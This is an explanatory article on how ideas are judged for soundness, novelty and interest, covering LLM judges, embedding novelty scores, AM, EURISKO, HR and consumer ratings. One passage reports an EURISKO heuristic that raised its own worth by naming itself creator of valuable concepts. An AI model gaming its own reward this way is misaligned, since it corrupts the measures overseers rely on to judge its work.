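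The labels come from reviewers who had read the whole paper. A plan that looks fine can still lead to poor results and a low mark, and it would be unfair to blame a model for approving it. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to label 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. The models approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers called weak, compared with 65.3% of those the reviewers' labels marked as weak in the same set. The reviewers' knowledge of the results therefore doesn't explain the models' leniency. However, only one researcher labelled each proposal, so it is unclear how often two experts would agree or how high a model could score.

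A comparison with some very crude rules is less flattering to the models. A rule that used only the length of the proposal classified 58.5% of the weak ones and 63.3% of the strong ones correctly. Its average of 60.9% is slightly better than that of the twelve models. (The team used the labels to set the cut-off, which gave the rule an advantage.)

The models' ratings do depend on the content of the plans. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 strong proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It had more trouble with ordinary faults, and sometimes it found the fault and approved the plan anyway. For example, one proposal was for a speech-processing system that would need less computation, but it listed no measure of speed or memory. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission and still rated the plan as strong. Asking a model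 only to list faults and letting a person decide which ones are fatal might work better, but Ho and colleagues did not test this.

Looking up earlier papers helped somewhat. ScholarEval, a system that searches the literature on each proposed method and gives a mark out of 10, approved every proposal when the pass mark was 6. With a pass mark of 8, it still approved about two-thirds of the weak ones. All of these models have newer versions, which may do better.

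A plan that really is sound can answer the question it asks. The kettle study can do that too.

### Measuring the distance to earlier work

To find out whether an idea is new, a judge has to compare it with what already exists. Programs usually do this with *embeddings*. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the distance between two texts is then:

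distance = 1 − cos(θ)

where θ is the angle between the arrows. Two arrows pointing the same way have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1.

The simplest novelty score is the distance to the nearest earlier text. A single neighbour can be a fluke, so *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) also uses the average distance to several nearest papers, and the number of papers within a certain radius. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, combines the closest paper with the average of all the papers that a search returns:

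similarity = 0.6 × highest similarity + 0.4 × average similarity

An idea with a similarity of 0.9 to one paper and an average similarity of 0.3 across all the papers scores 0.66. Another idea with a similarity of 0.5 to every paper scores 0.50, and the lower score means it counts as more novel. The weighting reflects the view that one nearly identical earlier paper reduces an idea's novelty more than many loosely similar ones.

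These scores are hard to compare between fields because papers in some fields lie closer together than in others. Wang, Cui and Jiang (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, proposed a relative measure. Their program finds the 100 papers nearest to an idea and calculates the idea's average distance to its 50 nearest papers. It then does the same for each of the 100 neighbours. The novelty score is the percentage of neighbours whose average distance is no larger than the idea's. If the idea's average is 0.30 and 80 of its neighbours have averages of 0.30 or less, the idea scores 80.

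They tested this on recent papers, which they labelled novel, and older, highly cited papers, which they labelled not novel. The average distance to the five nearest papers ranked a novel paper above a non-novel one 86% of the time in computer science and 70% of the time in medicine. When they mixed the two fields, the average distance ranked the novel paper higher only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The relative measure ranked the novel paper higher 82% of the time in computer science, 77% in medicine and 80% in the mixed set.

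Wang and colleagues used *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, as one example of a non-novel idea. The label is sensible if someone proposes the same idea now. The example also shows that the score has little to do with value, since the "non-novel" half of the test consists of some of the most cited papers in both fields. The test is fairly easy, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because a famous old paper is easier to recognise than a recent idea that is only slightly out of date.

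Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested novelty measures without labels. A paper's novelty score should go down if someone adds a copy or paraphrase of the paper to the collection of earlier work, or scatters some of its claims among several earlier papers. The table shows how often the score went down for five of the systems they tested.

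| Method | Exact copy | Paraphrase | A quarter of the claims, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest paper | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| Relative measure of Wang and colleagues | 99% | 97% | 53% |
| Claim-by-claim comparison (NovaScore) | 73% | 49% | 43% |
| LLM verdict after a literature search (AI Scientist) | 70% | 73% | 50% |
| LLM rating with retrieved papers (RAG-Novelty) | 28% | 26% | 24% |

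Distance measures take little compute and almost never miss a copy. They do worse when the overlap is spread across several earlier papers, because no single one resembles the new paper. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a reviewer had named an earlier paper that made a submission less original. Adding the named paper to the comparison collection lowered the score based on the nearest paper in only 25% of cases. The named paper was typically about the eighth closest, so a measure that used the twenty closest papers would have included it more than half the time.

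Comparing papers claim by claim should solve this, but NovaScore did it poorly. OpenNovelty writes an assessment that cites earlier papers. In a smaller test with all of a paper's claims scattered, it traced the overlap to the right source in 76% to 78% of cases and raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered papers. Even a perfect claim-by-claim comparison would miss contributions that come from combining known claims for the first time.

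The ratings from RAG-Novelty, in the bottom row, agreed well with the novelty scores that ICLR reviewers gave (a rank correlation of 0.69), but they usually didn't go down when the earlier work included a copy of the same paper. Liu and Zhai found that the agreement vanished when they looked only at accepted papers. Apparently, both the system's ratings and the reviewers' novelty scores reflected the papers' general quality. A novelty judge that agrees with reviewers' scores may therefore be measuring something other than novelty.

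### Asking a language model for a verdict

Another approach is to ask a language model whether the idea is new. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful version, the Idea Novelty Checker. It retrieves papers that might be relevant, reranks them by relevance, and has a model compare the idea with the top-ranked papers.

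LLM judgments of novelty may be unreliable. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* found that LLM judges consistently rated research questions written by models as highly novel and preferred them to questions reconstructed from real papers. Experts in the field preferred the questions from the papers.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far, with labels taken from the text of ICLR 2026 reviews. A language model picked out sentences in which a reviewer praised or disputed a paper's originality, and a person who checked 50 of these agreed with the model on 94% of them. A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and it was accepted with ratings in the top tenth of its area. The researchers reversed all these conditions for the less novel group. This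 gave them 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones.

They also wanted to test judges on machine-written ideas, which are what such judges mostly see. They gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the name of a research area and asked it for a novel idea. They paired each of the 154 results with a human idea and assumed the human idea was more novel. To check this assumption, they had a computer science professor judge 30 of the pairs without knowing which idea was which. They chose 25 of those pairs because their best judge had got them wrong. The professor judged the human idea more novel in all 30.

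The six judges were three GPT models (5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) and three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6). Each judge compared each pair six times, three times in each order, and its pick was the idea it chose more often. The results below give *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the judge picked the idea labelled as better. Ties count as wrong.

The wording of the question strongly affected GPT-5.4's judgments of novelty. One prompt said that reviewers for a top AI conference had judged one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 picked the human idea, which was labeled novel, over the generated one in 93.5% of pairs. When another prompt left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel, it did so in only 40.9%. The verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Wrong labels can't explain these changes, because the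 ideas were the same both times and at most one of two conflicting verdicts can be right.

On pairs of human papers, the same prompt change shifted GPT-5.4's results by only about 7 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. A developer who tested both judges on human papers would have picked GPT-5.4 as the steadier one, but it was much less steady on generated ideas.

It isn't clear why mentioning reviewers helps. Doing so may lead the model to predict which idea would do well at a conference, which isn't quite the same as judging novelty. The novel papers in this test also had top ratings, so a judge that recognised good papers would have scored well, as RAG-Novelty did.

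The instability also affects comparisons between generators, a common use for these judges. Sternlicht and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker Claude model. The stronger model won 38.3% of the pairs under the team's usual prompt and 66.9% under the one that mentioned reviewers. A developer could therefore make a new generator look much more original by rewording the judge's prompt.

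Neither related work nor more reasoning helped the judges much. Giving them five abstracts of related work raised pairwise accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some judges. Reducing their reasoning effort from high to low lowered accuracy by at most 7 points, and some judges improved. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches cost ten times as much as the judges with standard retrieval and did no better. The Idea Novelty Checker, which four members of the team had helped to build, scored lower than the team's cheapest simple prompt.

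Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which retrieval had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge accepted an idea that combined two concepts, but after receiving a paper on each concept, it called the same idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In others, the judge correctly dismissed a generated idea as a mixture of familiar methods, then changed its verdict because none of the five abstracts, a very small sample of what people already know, described that exact mixture. The prompt probably encouraged this by defining novelty in relation to the papers supplied.

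### Useless novelty and useful copies

Even a perfect measure of novelty would give high scores to nonsense. If a vector points in a random direction in 1,024 dimensions, the number Wang and colleagues used, its cosine with any given paper's vector averages 0 and is rarely above 0.1 or below -0.1. Its cosine distance from almost every paper is therefore close to 1, which would make it score as more original than nearly anything a researcher would propose. A sentence of gibberish won't produce a truly random vector, but something similar happens with real data. *Graph Diffusion Transformers for Multi-Conditional Molecular Generation* (2024) describes a program called AddCarbon that adds carbon atoms at random to known molecules. It scores 99.94% for novelty, but the molecules it produces have no practical use.

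How people calculate the score can make this worse. *Adversarial Learned Molecular Graph Inference and Generation* (2019) points out that earlier work measured novelty as a share of valid molecules only. If a program produces 100 molecules, of which five are valid and all five are new, its novelty is 100% by that method but 5% as a share of everything it produced.

Psychologists have the same trouble with a creativity test that asks people for ten words as different from one another as possible and scores the average distance between them. Someone could take this test without any creativity by drawing words at random from a dictionary, so *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) uses random drawing as a baseline. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) describes a revised test that adds a cue word and counts a word's novelty only if the word is relevant to the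 cue. Similarly, a judge of ideas can first check whether an idea addresses the problem, and score its novelty only if it does.

The opposite mistake is to reject a useful idea because it is old. Suppose a clinic has 50 appointments a day and patients forget ten of them. A nurse suggests sending text-message reminders, as the dentist across the road has done for years. Any of the measures above would score the idea near zero for novelty. But if reminders bring in half the patients who forget, the clinic fills five more appointments a day. The idea's age also helps, because the dentist can tell the nurse what the messages cost and how many patients they bring in.

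A search for earlier work is still worth doing here, but the nurse needs to learn from it whether this clinic already sends reminders and how well they have worked elsewhere. A near-identical predecessor is usually a reason to stop work on a research paper, but for the clinic it is evidence that the plan works. A novelty score alone hides this difference, so the system should also show the closest earlier ideas and say where people have tried them.

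## Formal measures of how interesting an idea is

An idea can be sound and new but still dull, and a program that could detect this without asking anyone would save people a lot of reading. Since the 1970s, programmers have tried to write formulas for what is usually called *interestingness*, mostly in mathematics, where a proof checker can settle whether a theorem is true. Interestingness is a narrow proxy for value, because a theorem that delights mathematicians may never benefit anyone else.

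### AM's agenda

Douglas Lenat wrote the program *AM* as his doctoral project at Stanford (Lenat, 1976). AM started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and about 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, but no theorem to prove or problem to solve. It kept an agenda of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and repeatedly carried out the one with the highest priority. Each task could produce new concepts, which led to more tasks.

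Each AM heuristic that proposed a task also gave a reason for it, rated up to 1,000. One heuristic looked for conditions that things rarely meet. When AM compared 244 random pairs of lists, the two lists were equal in only two pairs. The heuristic therefore proposed a looser version of equality, and rated its reason at three times the ratio of failures to successes, or 3 × 242/2 = 363. The looser version was "has the same length as", an early step towards numbers.

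One formula then combined the ratings into a priority:

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000 × (0.2 × A + 0.3 × F + 0.5 × C)

Each R is the rating of one reason, and the part before the multiplication sign can't exceed 1. A, F and C are the worth of the action, of the kind of information wanted and of the concept. Lenat's example is the task of checking examples of prime numbers. Checking has a worth of 100, examples 700 and primes 800, so the weighted sum is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. The task has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, which make the part before the multiplication sign 0.648. The priority is therefore 0.648 × 630, or about 408. If that were the highest priority on the agenda, AM would work on the task for about 41 seconds of computer time.

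Lenat called the formula an ad hoc guess and found that its exact form hardly mattered, as long as a good new reason raised a task's priority, a repeated reason left it roughly unchanged, and tasks about better concepts ranked higher. The numbers that went into it were Lenat's own judgements, since Lenat set the worth of each action and each kind of information by hand and wrote every formula for rating a reason. AM could run without human input largely because these judgements were built in, but it also printed its top few tasks so that the user could choose a different one.

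AM arrived at natural numbers, multiplication, divisors and primes. One of its heuristics was to look at whatever gives an extreme result. When AM applied this to the number of divisors, it found numbers with very few, which are the primes, and numbers with unusually many. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes how AM used another heuristic to restrict addition to primes. The sums seemed to be the even numbers, and AM proposed a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

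Haase, who rebuilt parts of AM, also explains how the program came to have a concept of numbers. AM had a concept called "BAGS-OF-Ts", in which a collection of five identical marks stood for every list with five items. Lenat renamed this concept "Numbers". The new name didn't affect how the program worked, but it made a printout much more impressive to people who already knew how numbers are used.

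### Why AM ran out of good ideas

After about 200 discoveries, AM began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Other researchers had trouble working out what had made the first 200 so good. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as an example of a wider problem in AI research, where techniques that performed impressively remained "somewhat obscure" and gave others little to build on.

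Lenat first thought that AM had failed because its heuristics were about sets and no longer suited the number theory it had reached. His next program, EURISKO, therefore treated heuristics as concepts that it could modify. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM's concepts were short programs in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that a small change to a useful concept often produced another useful concept. For instance, deleting the part of a list-comparing program that checks the contents leaves a program that checks whether the lists are equally long. Lenat and a colleague, Brown, argued in 1984 that this close match between the language and the subject had been critical to AM's success. The same kind of change to a useful heuristic, however, almost always made it useless, so EURISKO needed a new language in which small changes to heuristics would make sense.

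By 1987 Lenat had a third explanation, that such programs need much of the knowledge people share. In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) complained that nobody had tested any of the three explanations. He suggested that AM's ways of combining concepts produced so many interesting ones that almost any search would have found them. In support of this, another program had already reached addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms by trying its operations exhaustively, without heuristics. Dietterich doesn't list primes or Goldbach's conjecture among its results, so the heuristics may have helped AM find those. But if Dietterich was right, the early 62.5% mostly reflected a high base rate of interesting concepts. AM's measure of interest was not really tested until good concepts became rare, and then it performed badly.

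EURISKO did much better at Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. It could adjust the worth of a concept according to the results of simulated battles. The worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because armour stopped them so easily. After some 10,000 battles, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won the 1981 American championship. It won again in 1982 under new rules, and the organisers asked Lenat not to come back. Lenat, who had weeded out mistakes each morning, gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%.

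A program that designs fleets can test them in battle, but mathematics has no equivalent test for concepts. Even EURISKO's worth numbers could stop reflecting usefulness. In one run, the worth of a new heuristic kept rising, and Lenat found that it only looked for the most valuable concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

### HR and measures learned from a textbook

Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000), in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, compared how five discovery programs estimated interestingness. Colton's program, HR, used short formulas that apply to any concept. Applicability, for example, is the share of known cases that are examples of the concept. Among the numbers from 1 to 20, eight are prime, so primes score 0.4. Even numbers score 0.5, numbers that are both odd and even score 0, and numbers that are equal to themselves score 1.

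HR's best-known invention is the refactorable number, a number divisible by the number of divisors it has. Twelve is refactorable because it has six divisors and is divisible by six. The Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, whose sequences are supposed to be interesting, accepted 17 of HR's inventions, but its standard for interest is fairly low. Refactorable numbers turned out to have appeared in a 1990 paper, and they have remained a curiosity.

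Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, tested HR's measures against something closer to what people value, a list of 180 concepts and statements from an introductory number theory book. A program started with a little arithmetic and had 60 seconds to build new concepts, using one of the measures to guide which ones it developed further. The score was the average number of the 180 that the program reached over many runs.

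| Measure | How it is calculated | Items reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random choice | 4.4 |
| Parsimony | 1 ÷ number of inputs and outputs | 4.9 |
| Novelty | Share of known concepts with the same examples (low if new) | 5.1 |
| Applicability | Share of known cases that are examples | 5.7 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 ÷ number of steps needed to build the concept | 8.6 |
| HR measures combined | Equal weights | 5.9 |
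| Learned measure | A program evolved by a language model | 22.4 |
| Learned measure with reusable parts | The same, with a library of useful subroutines | 24.0 |

The combination also included productivity, the share of known concepts whose construction uses the concept being scored. The combination did worse than comprehensibility alone. Comprehensibility favours concepts that take few steps to build, so it suits those at the start of a textbook but would give lower scores to those in later chapters.

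To learn a measure, Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write small scoring programs, tested each one, and asked the model for variations on the best. This evolution was important, because 64 programs that GPT-4o wrote in a single attempt averaged only 6.5. The subroutine library gave no reliable advantage, since its results varied widely between runs and it did worse than the simpler method from the other two starting points. The learned measures also overrated equality, which is useful early on, so the theory filled up with redundant or empty statements.

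These measures still relied on human judgments of what makes a good concept, taken from the book. The same 180 items were used both to select the programs and to grade them, so the result doesn't show that a learned measure would identify a good concept that isn't in a book yet.

### Rewards for learning and for being different

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a measure that needs no list of approved answers. It rewards a program for *compression progress*, meaning that the program has found a shorter way to describe what it has seen:

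reward = L(old model) − L(new model)

L is the number of bits needed to store everything observed so far, including the model that describes it. Suppose a program stores the times of 700 high tides, about a year's worth, at 11 bits each, for a total of 7,700 bits. It then finds that high tides come about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart. If the rule takes 100 bits to write down and each tide needs a 5-bit correction, the total falls to 3,600 bits, and the reward is the difference, 4,100. Reading the same table again earns nothing, because the program has no new pattern to find in it. A list of lottery results also earns nothing, because no rule makes it shorter. The reward therefore favors data containing patterns that the program hasn't found yet but is able to find.

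That is a fair description of curiosity, and it would keep a program away from noise and from what it already knows. But the formula has no term for helping people avoid drowning, as the tide table does, so a broken shop sign that flickers by an equally simple rule would also earn 4,100. The formula would give nothing for telling a fisherman tomorrow's tide, because the program already knows it.

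*Novelty search*, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, drops the idea of a goal altogether. It works like this:

1. Run each candidate and record what it does, such as where a robot in a maze ends up.
2. Find the k most similar results among the current candidates and an archive of earlier ones.
3. Score the candidate by its average distance from those k results.
4. Add the most unusual results to the archive, and make the next candidates by varying the highest scorers.

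Suppose earlier robots stopped 2, 3, 3 and 9 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. A robot that stops at 4 metres is 1 metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 1. One that stops at 14 metres is 5 metres from one neighbour and 11 from the other, so it scores the average, 8, and becomes a parent of the next batch. In a maze, this scoring can work better than rewarding robots for getting close to the exit, because the way out may first lead away from the exit. A robot that only tries to get closer will then get stuck in a dead end, with a wall between it and the exit.

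The embedding distances in the previous section compare descriptions of ideas, whereas novelty search compares what candidates do. This removes some false novelty, because two differently worded ideas with the same result count as the same. But novelty search can still reward failures, such as a bridge that collapses in a new way. Someone also has to choose what to record. If the designer of a chair-making program records only height and colour, the program will search for new combinations of those two features, regardless of comfort.

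Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, points out that compression progress and novelty search both define interest relative to the program and its own history, so what interests the program can drift away from what interests anyone else. Simonton's creativity formula prevents this by including a usefulness score. Somebody has to supply that score, so the formula can combine a judgement of value with other factors but can't replace it.

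### Asking a model trained on human writing

*OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to judge which learnable tasks are interesting for AI agents that keep learning new skills without a fixed goal. Such an agent can easily find tasks it can learn, but most of them aren't worth learning. For example, a kitchen robot could spend years learning to put a cup down one centimetre further to the left and make measurable progress every day. The method assumes that a model trained on a great deal of human writing has learned what people find interesting, even though nobody can define it.

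Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also has a language model invent the tasks and write the code for them. The model can't read the whole archive of tasks at once, so it works from a few related ones. The system then finds the archived tasks most similar to the new one and has a model judge whether the new task is novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. The task joins the archive only if it passes this check. Gangloff notes that some mathematical discovery systems from 2026 similarly leave the decision to language-model critics.

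These systems draw on people's judgements indirectly, through what people have written. That may favour subjects that people enjoy writing about over subjects such as leaking school roofs. Researchers can also test whether language models reflect people's judgements. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and for difficulty, after thinking about each for at least a minute. The 18 problems included "What is 28 + 13?" to check that participants were paying attention. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

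The models' average ratings explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. When the people were split into two halves, each half's ratings explained 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models predicted people's ratings about as well as other people did. But difficulty explained 90% or more of the variation in interest ratings from the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 47% for a typical person. Someone who used such a model to choose homework would get hard problems, whether or not people found them interesting.

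Ratings also varied more between people than between repeated answers from one model. The pooled ratings of four models, three from Mistral and one from OpenAI, matched the spread of human ratings about as well as one half of the people matched the other half. An average rating may be enough to choose one problem for a whole class, but a tutor choosing a problem for each pupil needs to know how ratings vary between people.

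Then Mishra and colleagues had three of the models write 90 problems, removed the invalid ones, and asked 30 people to rate the rest. People found many of them interesting, but the language models were poor at predicting which. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the human ratings, too weak to rule out chance in a sample this small. The models that agreed best with people about human-written problems had no clear advantage on the machine-written ones. This is a concern for any system in which one model writes problems and another selects among them, because the selector would see only machine-written problems.

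### What mathematicians single out

Asking people to rate problems shows what interests them within a minute or two. Gangloff instead used choices that mathematicians had already made in their work. Mathlib is a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs, written by many volunteers. Contributors list the main results at the top of each file, 3,205 theorems in all. Others appear on lists such as "100 theorems", and 1,684 have a name, like Fermat's little theorem. Gangloff treated each of these as a sign that a theorem is interesting and tried to predict them from features that a program can measure as soon as a proof is finished, including the lengths of the statement and the proof, the length of the chain of earlier results the proof depends on, and the number of areas of mathematics it draws on.

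The table gives pairwise accuracy. Each pair has two theorems from the same area, one singled out and one not. The language model was Qwen2.5-32B, an older model of modest size, and it received only the theorem's statement.

| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length ÷ statement length | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Length of the chain of earlier results | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
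| How much later theorems use it | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| All features available at the start | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Starting features and language model | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

No single feature did as well as the combination, which is a problem for discovery systems that rely on one. Later use was a surprisingly weak guide, and adding it to the other features made practically no difference. When the language model was also given the proof, it matched the features for main results and named theorems and did better than them on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes its advantage on the lists to the model having learned which theorems people teach and write surveys about.

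The formula favours a theorem with a short statement and a long proof that rests on a deep chain of results from several areas, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. The formula gives a theorem a lower score if a general language model assigns its statement a low probability. That low probability may reflect clumsy notation, which differs from a mathematician's surprise that something is true. The penalty may therefore be compatible with the view of psychologists who consider surprise part of creativity, even though the two seem to conflict.

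As far as these features can show, mathematicians in different areas, such as algebra and probability, want the same things from a theorem. Weights fitted separately to each area predicted its main results slightly worse than weights fitted to all areas together. One shared set of weights also kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive signal for each of the three kinds of distinction. On Metamath, a library that other people built on a different logical system, the shared weights ranked the "100 theorems" correctly in 76.9% of pairs, against 77.8% for weights fitted to Metamath itself. Individual authors had stable tastes of their own, but these were small compared with what they shared.

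The method needs formal proofs to work well. In ordinary research papers, Gangloff tried to predict which theorems the introductions mention. Predictions from features of the statement alone were right for 52.9% of pairs, barely better than guessing, while the language model's were right for 66.9%. The model did slightly better on papers posted after its release, so memory of famous papers can't explain its result.

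Someone thought every theorem in Mathlib was worth writing up, so these tests mostly separate main results from supporting ones. A generator's output includes much duller theorems. To approximate that output, Gangloff had a language model write dull versions of 1,467 singled-out results, for example by making them needlessly narrow or weak. Without the features that revealed the answer through the surrounding text, the formula ranked the original above its dull versions in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing. This small advantage came from learning patterns in how the model wrote the variants, and it disappeared on a new type of variant. A program that generates thousands of theorems will produce many near-copies of each good one, and this formula can't yet choose between them.

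The main definitions, which Mathlib's contributors also list, were even harder to identify. The starting features picked them out in only 60.9% of pairs, and the language model in 54.9%. The best guide was how much a definition was used in later work, at 67.7%. That makes sense, since a definition is a tool, and it is hard to judge a tool before anyone has used it. Lenat made a similar point about AM's concepts in a footnote to his thesis, where he wrote that "worthwhile" can only be judged in hindsight. Gangloff suggests that a discovery program should keep new definitions provisionally and see how they turn out.

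### Problems that people had already chosen

AI's most famous mathematical results of 2026 mostly avoided this difficulty, because people had chosen the questions. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in 2026. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, so they knew without a formula that either a proof or a disproof would be interesting. The model still had to produce a correct answer, which mathematicians could check.

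Gangloff argues that such results come from pursuing a fixed objective within an existing framework, while mathematicians also decide which questions to ask and which definitions to write down. The disproof is therefore strong evidence that AI can answer valuable questions, but very little evidence that it can recognise a new valuable question. Anyone who wants useful output soon has reason to start from a list of problems that people already care about, because answers to those problems are far more likely to be valuable. The list will leave out any question that nobody has thought of yet, and it reflects the tastes of the mathematicians who keep it, which may differ from the needs of an engineer who has to compute something.

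Another result from 2026 shows that a measure of interest can be a poor guide to an idea's value. Claude, Anthropic's model, took eleven days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, largely on its own. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, so the statement's novelty score would be near zero. But they gained a proof that a computer can check line by line, along with formal definitions and smaller results that other projects may be able to reuse. If Gangloff's findings about definitions hold here, nobody will know how valuable those definitions and results are until other people have tried to build on them.

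## Asking people to judge ideas

Students have a fair idea of whether they would buy a high-heeled shoe with a folding heel, but no formula can predict this. Asking people is slower than running a program, and the answers depend on the people chosen, the wording of the question and the number of replies. The answers are still a proxy for the idea's value, because someone who praises the shoe may never buy it.

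### Experts and intended users

The best-known way to ask experts is the *consensual assessment technique*, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. To judge a set of poems, for instance, a researcher recruits several poets and asks each to rate every poem for creativity, without defining creativity for them. The poets work alone, read the poems in different random orders, and rate them against one another instead of against an ideal poem. If the ratings agree, the researcher averages them. The technique assumes that experts who haven't conferred will agree only if they have recognised the same quality, but poets who trained together may also agree because they share prejudices.

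In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) call the technique one of the most highly regarded tools in creativity research, but point out that a team of experts is often difficult or expensive to assemble. Some researchers have used nonexperts instead, and Kaufman and colleagues question whether they are a valid substitute.

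For a household product, however, the nonexperts are the customers. Kornish and Ulrich (2014), in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, compared consumers' and experts' ratings using Quirky, a company that developed products from ideas sent in by the public and showed both the original ideas and the sales on its website. Bettencourt (2017), in *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?*, describes how the researchers showed the original ideas for 160 products to people who didn't know the products. Consumers rated how likely they would be to buy each product on a five-point scale, and experts in marketing and product development estimated how many units it would sell on a ten-point scale. When consumers rated an idea one standard deviation higher, the product sold at a rate about 50% higher. The experts' ratings predicted sales less well.

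Part of the consumers' advantage was their number. Kornish told Morwood in an interview that about 100 consumers had rated each idea, against only seven experts, and that the experts had not agreed with one another. A standard formula, called Spearman–Brown, shows how much the size of a panel matters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the correlation between the ratings of any two of them. The formula gives the expected correlation between this panel's average ratings and those of a second panel of the same size. If r is only 0.1, seven judges reach 0.44, twenty reach 0.69 and a hundred reach 0.92. Seven experts with an r of 0.2 would reach 0.64, which is still below the twenty judges. So the Quirky result is a good reason to ask a crowd of customers, but it doesn't show that one customer knows more than one expert. Kornish and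 Ulrich found that as few as 20 consumers gave reliable predictions, which makes such a panel affordable.

All 160 ideas had already beaten more than a hundred others in Quirky's weekly contests. The contests had removed the obviously bad ideas, so the ratings might have looked even more useful if people had rated all the submissions. The result probably doesn't extend to products that buyers can't assess. For example, heart patients can say what they want to be able to do again, but not whether a new valve will leak.

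Averaging many judges' ratings cancels out their independent errors but not the biases they share. *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End* (Kornish and Jones, 2021) found that people rate an idea more highly when its description is longer. Adding more judges won't remove that bias, but making the descriptions equal in length should reduce it.

### Asking whether people would buy it

A question about *purchase intent* asks people what they would do themselves, which they know more about than what everyone else would do. The usual answers run from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase", and researchers often give the five answers weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose that, of 20 people, 2 would definitely buy a lamp, 5 probably would, 6 might, 4 probably wouldn't and 3 definitely wouldn't. The lamp's score is:

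(2 × 1 + 5 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / 20 = 0.49

The score is mainly useful for ranking the lamp against other ideas. Its weights are a convention, so it doesn't mean that 49% of people will buy the lamp.

Purchase intent reflects a product's value to the buyer but not its effects on others, such as the noise neighbours hear from a leaf blower. It also suits only things that people buy. A clinic that wants to send reminders would do better to ask patients how useful a text message would be, and a funder choosing between research projects usually asks for a judgement of overall worth. People judging overall worth can also consider harms to others, but the funder can't tell from their answers whether they did.

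The 2023 working paper *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* used purchase intent to compare students' ideas with those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) report a later version of the experiment, with further checks, in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*. In 2021, before such tools were common, MBA students had proposed products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The team picked 200 of these at random. GPT-4 produced 100 ideas from the same instructions and another 100 after seeing six successful ideas from earlier classes. About 20 college-age Americans rated each idea without knowing where it came from.

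| Source | Ideas | Average purchase intent | Ideas among the top 40 | Average novelty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 40.4% | 5 | 40.6% |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 46.4% | 15 | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 with examples | 100 | 49.3% | 20 | 36.1% |

GPT-4's writing style doesn't account for its ideas' lead of 6 to 9 percentage points in purchase intent. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite all 200 student ideas in its own style. Purchase intent rose by 0.9 points, which could be chance, and the data ruled out a gain of more than 2.3 points.

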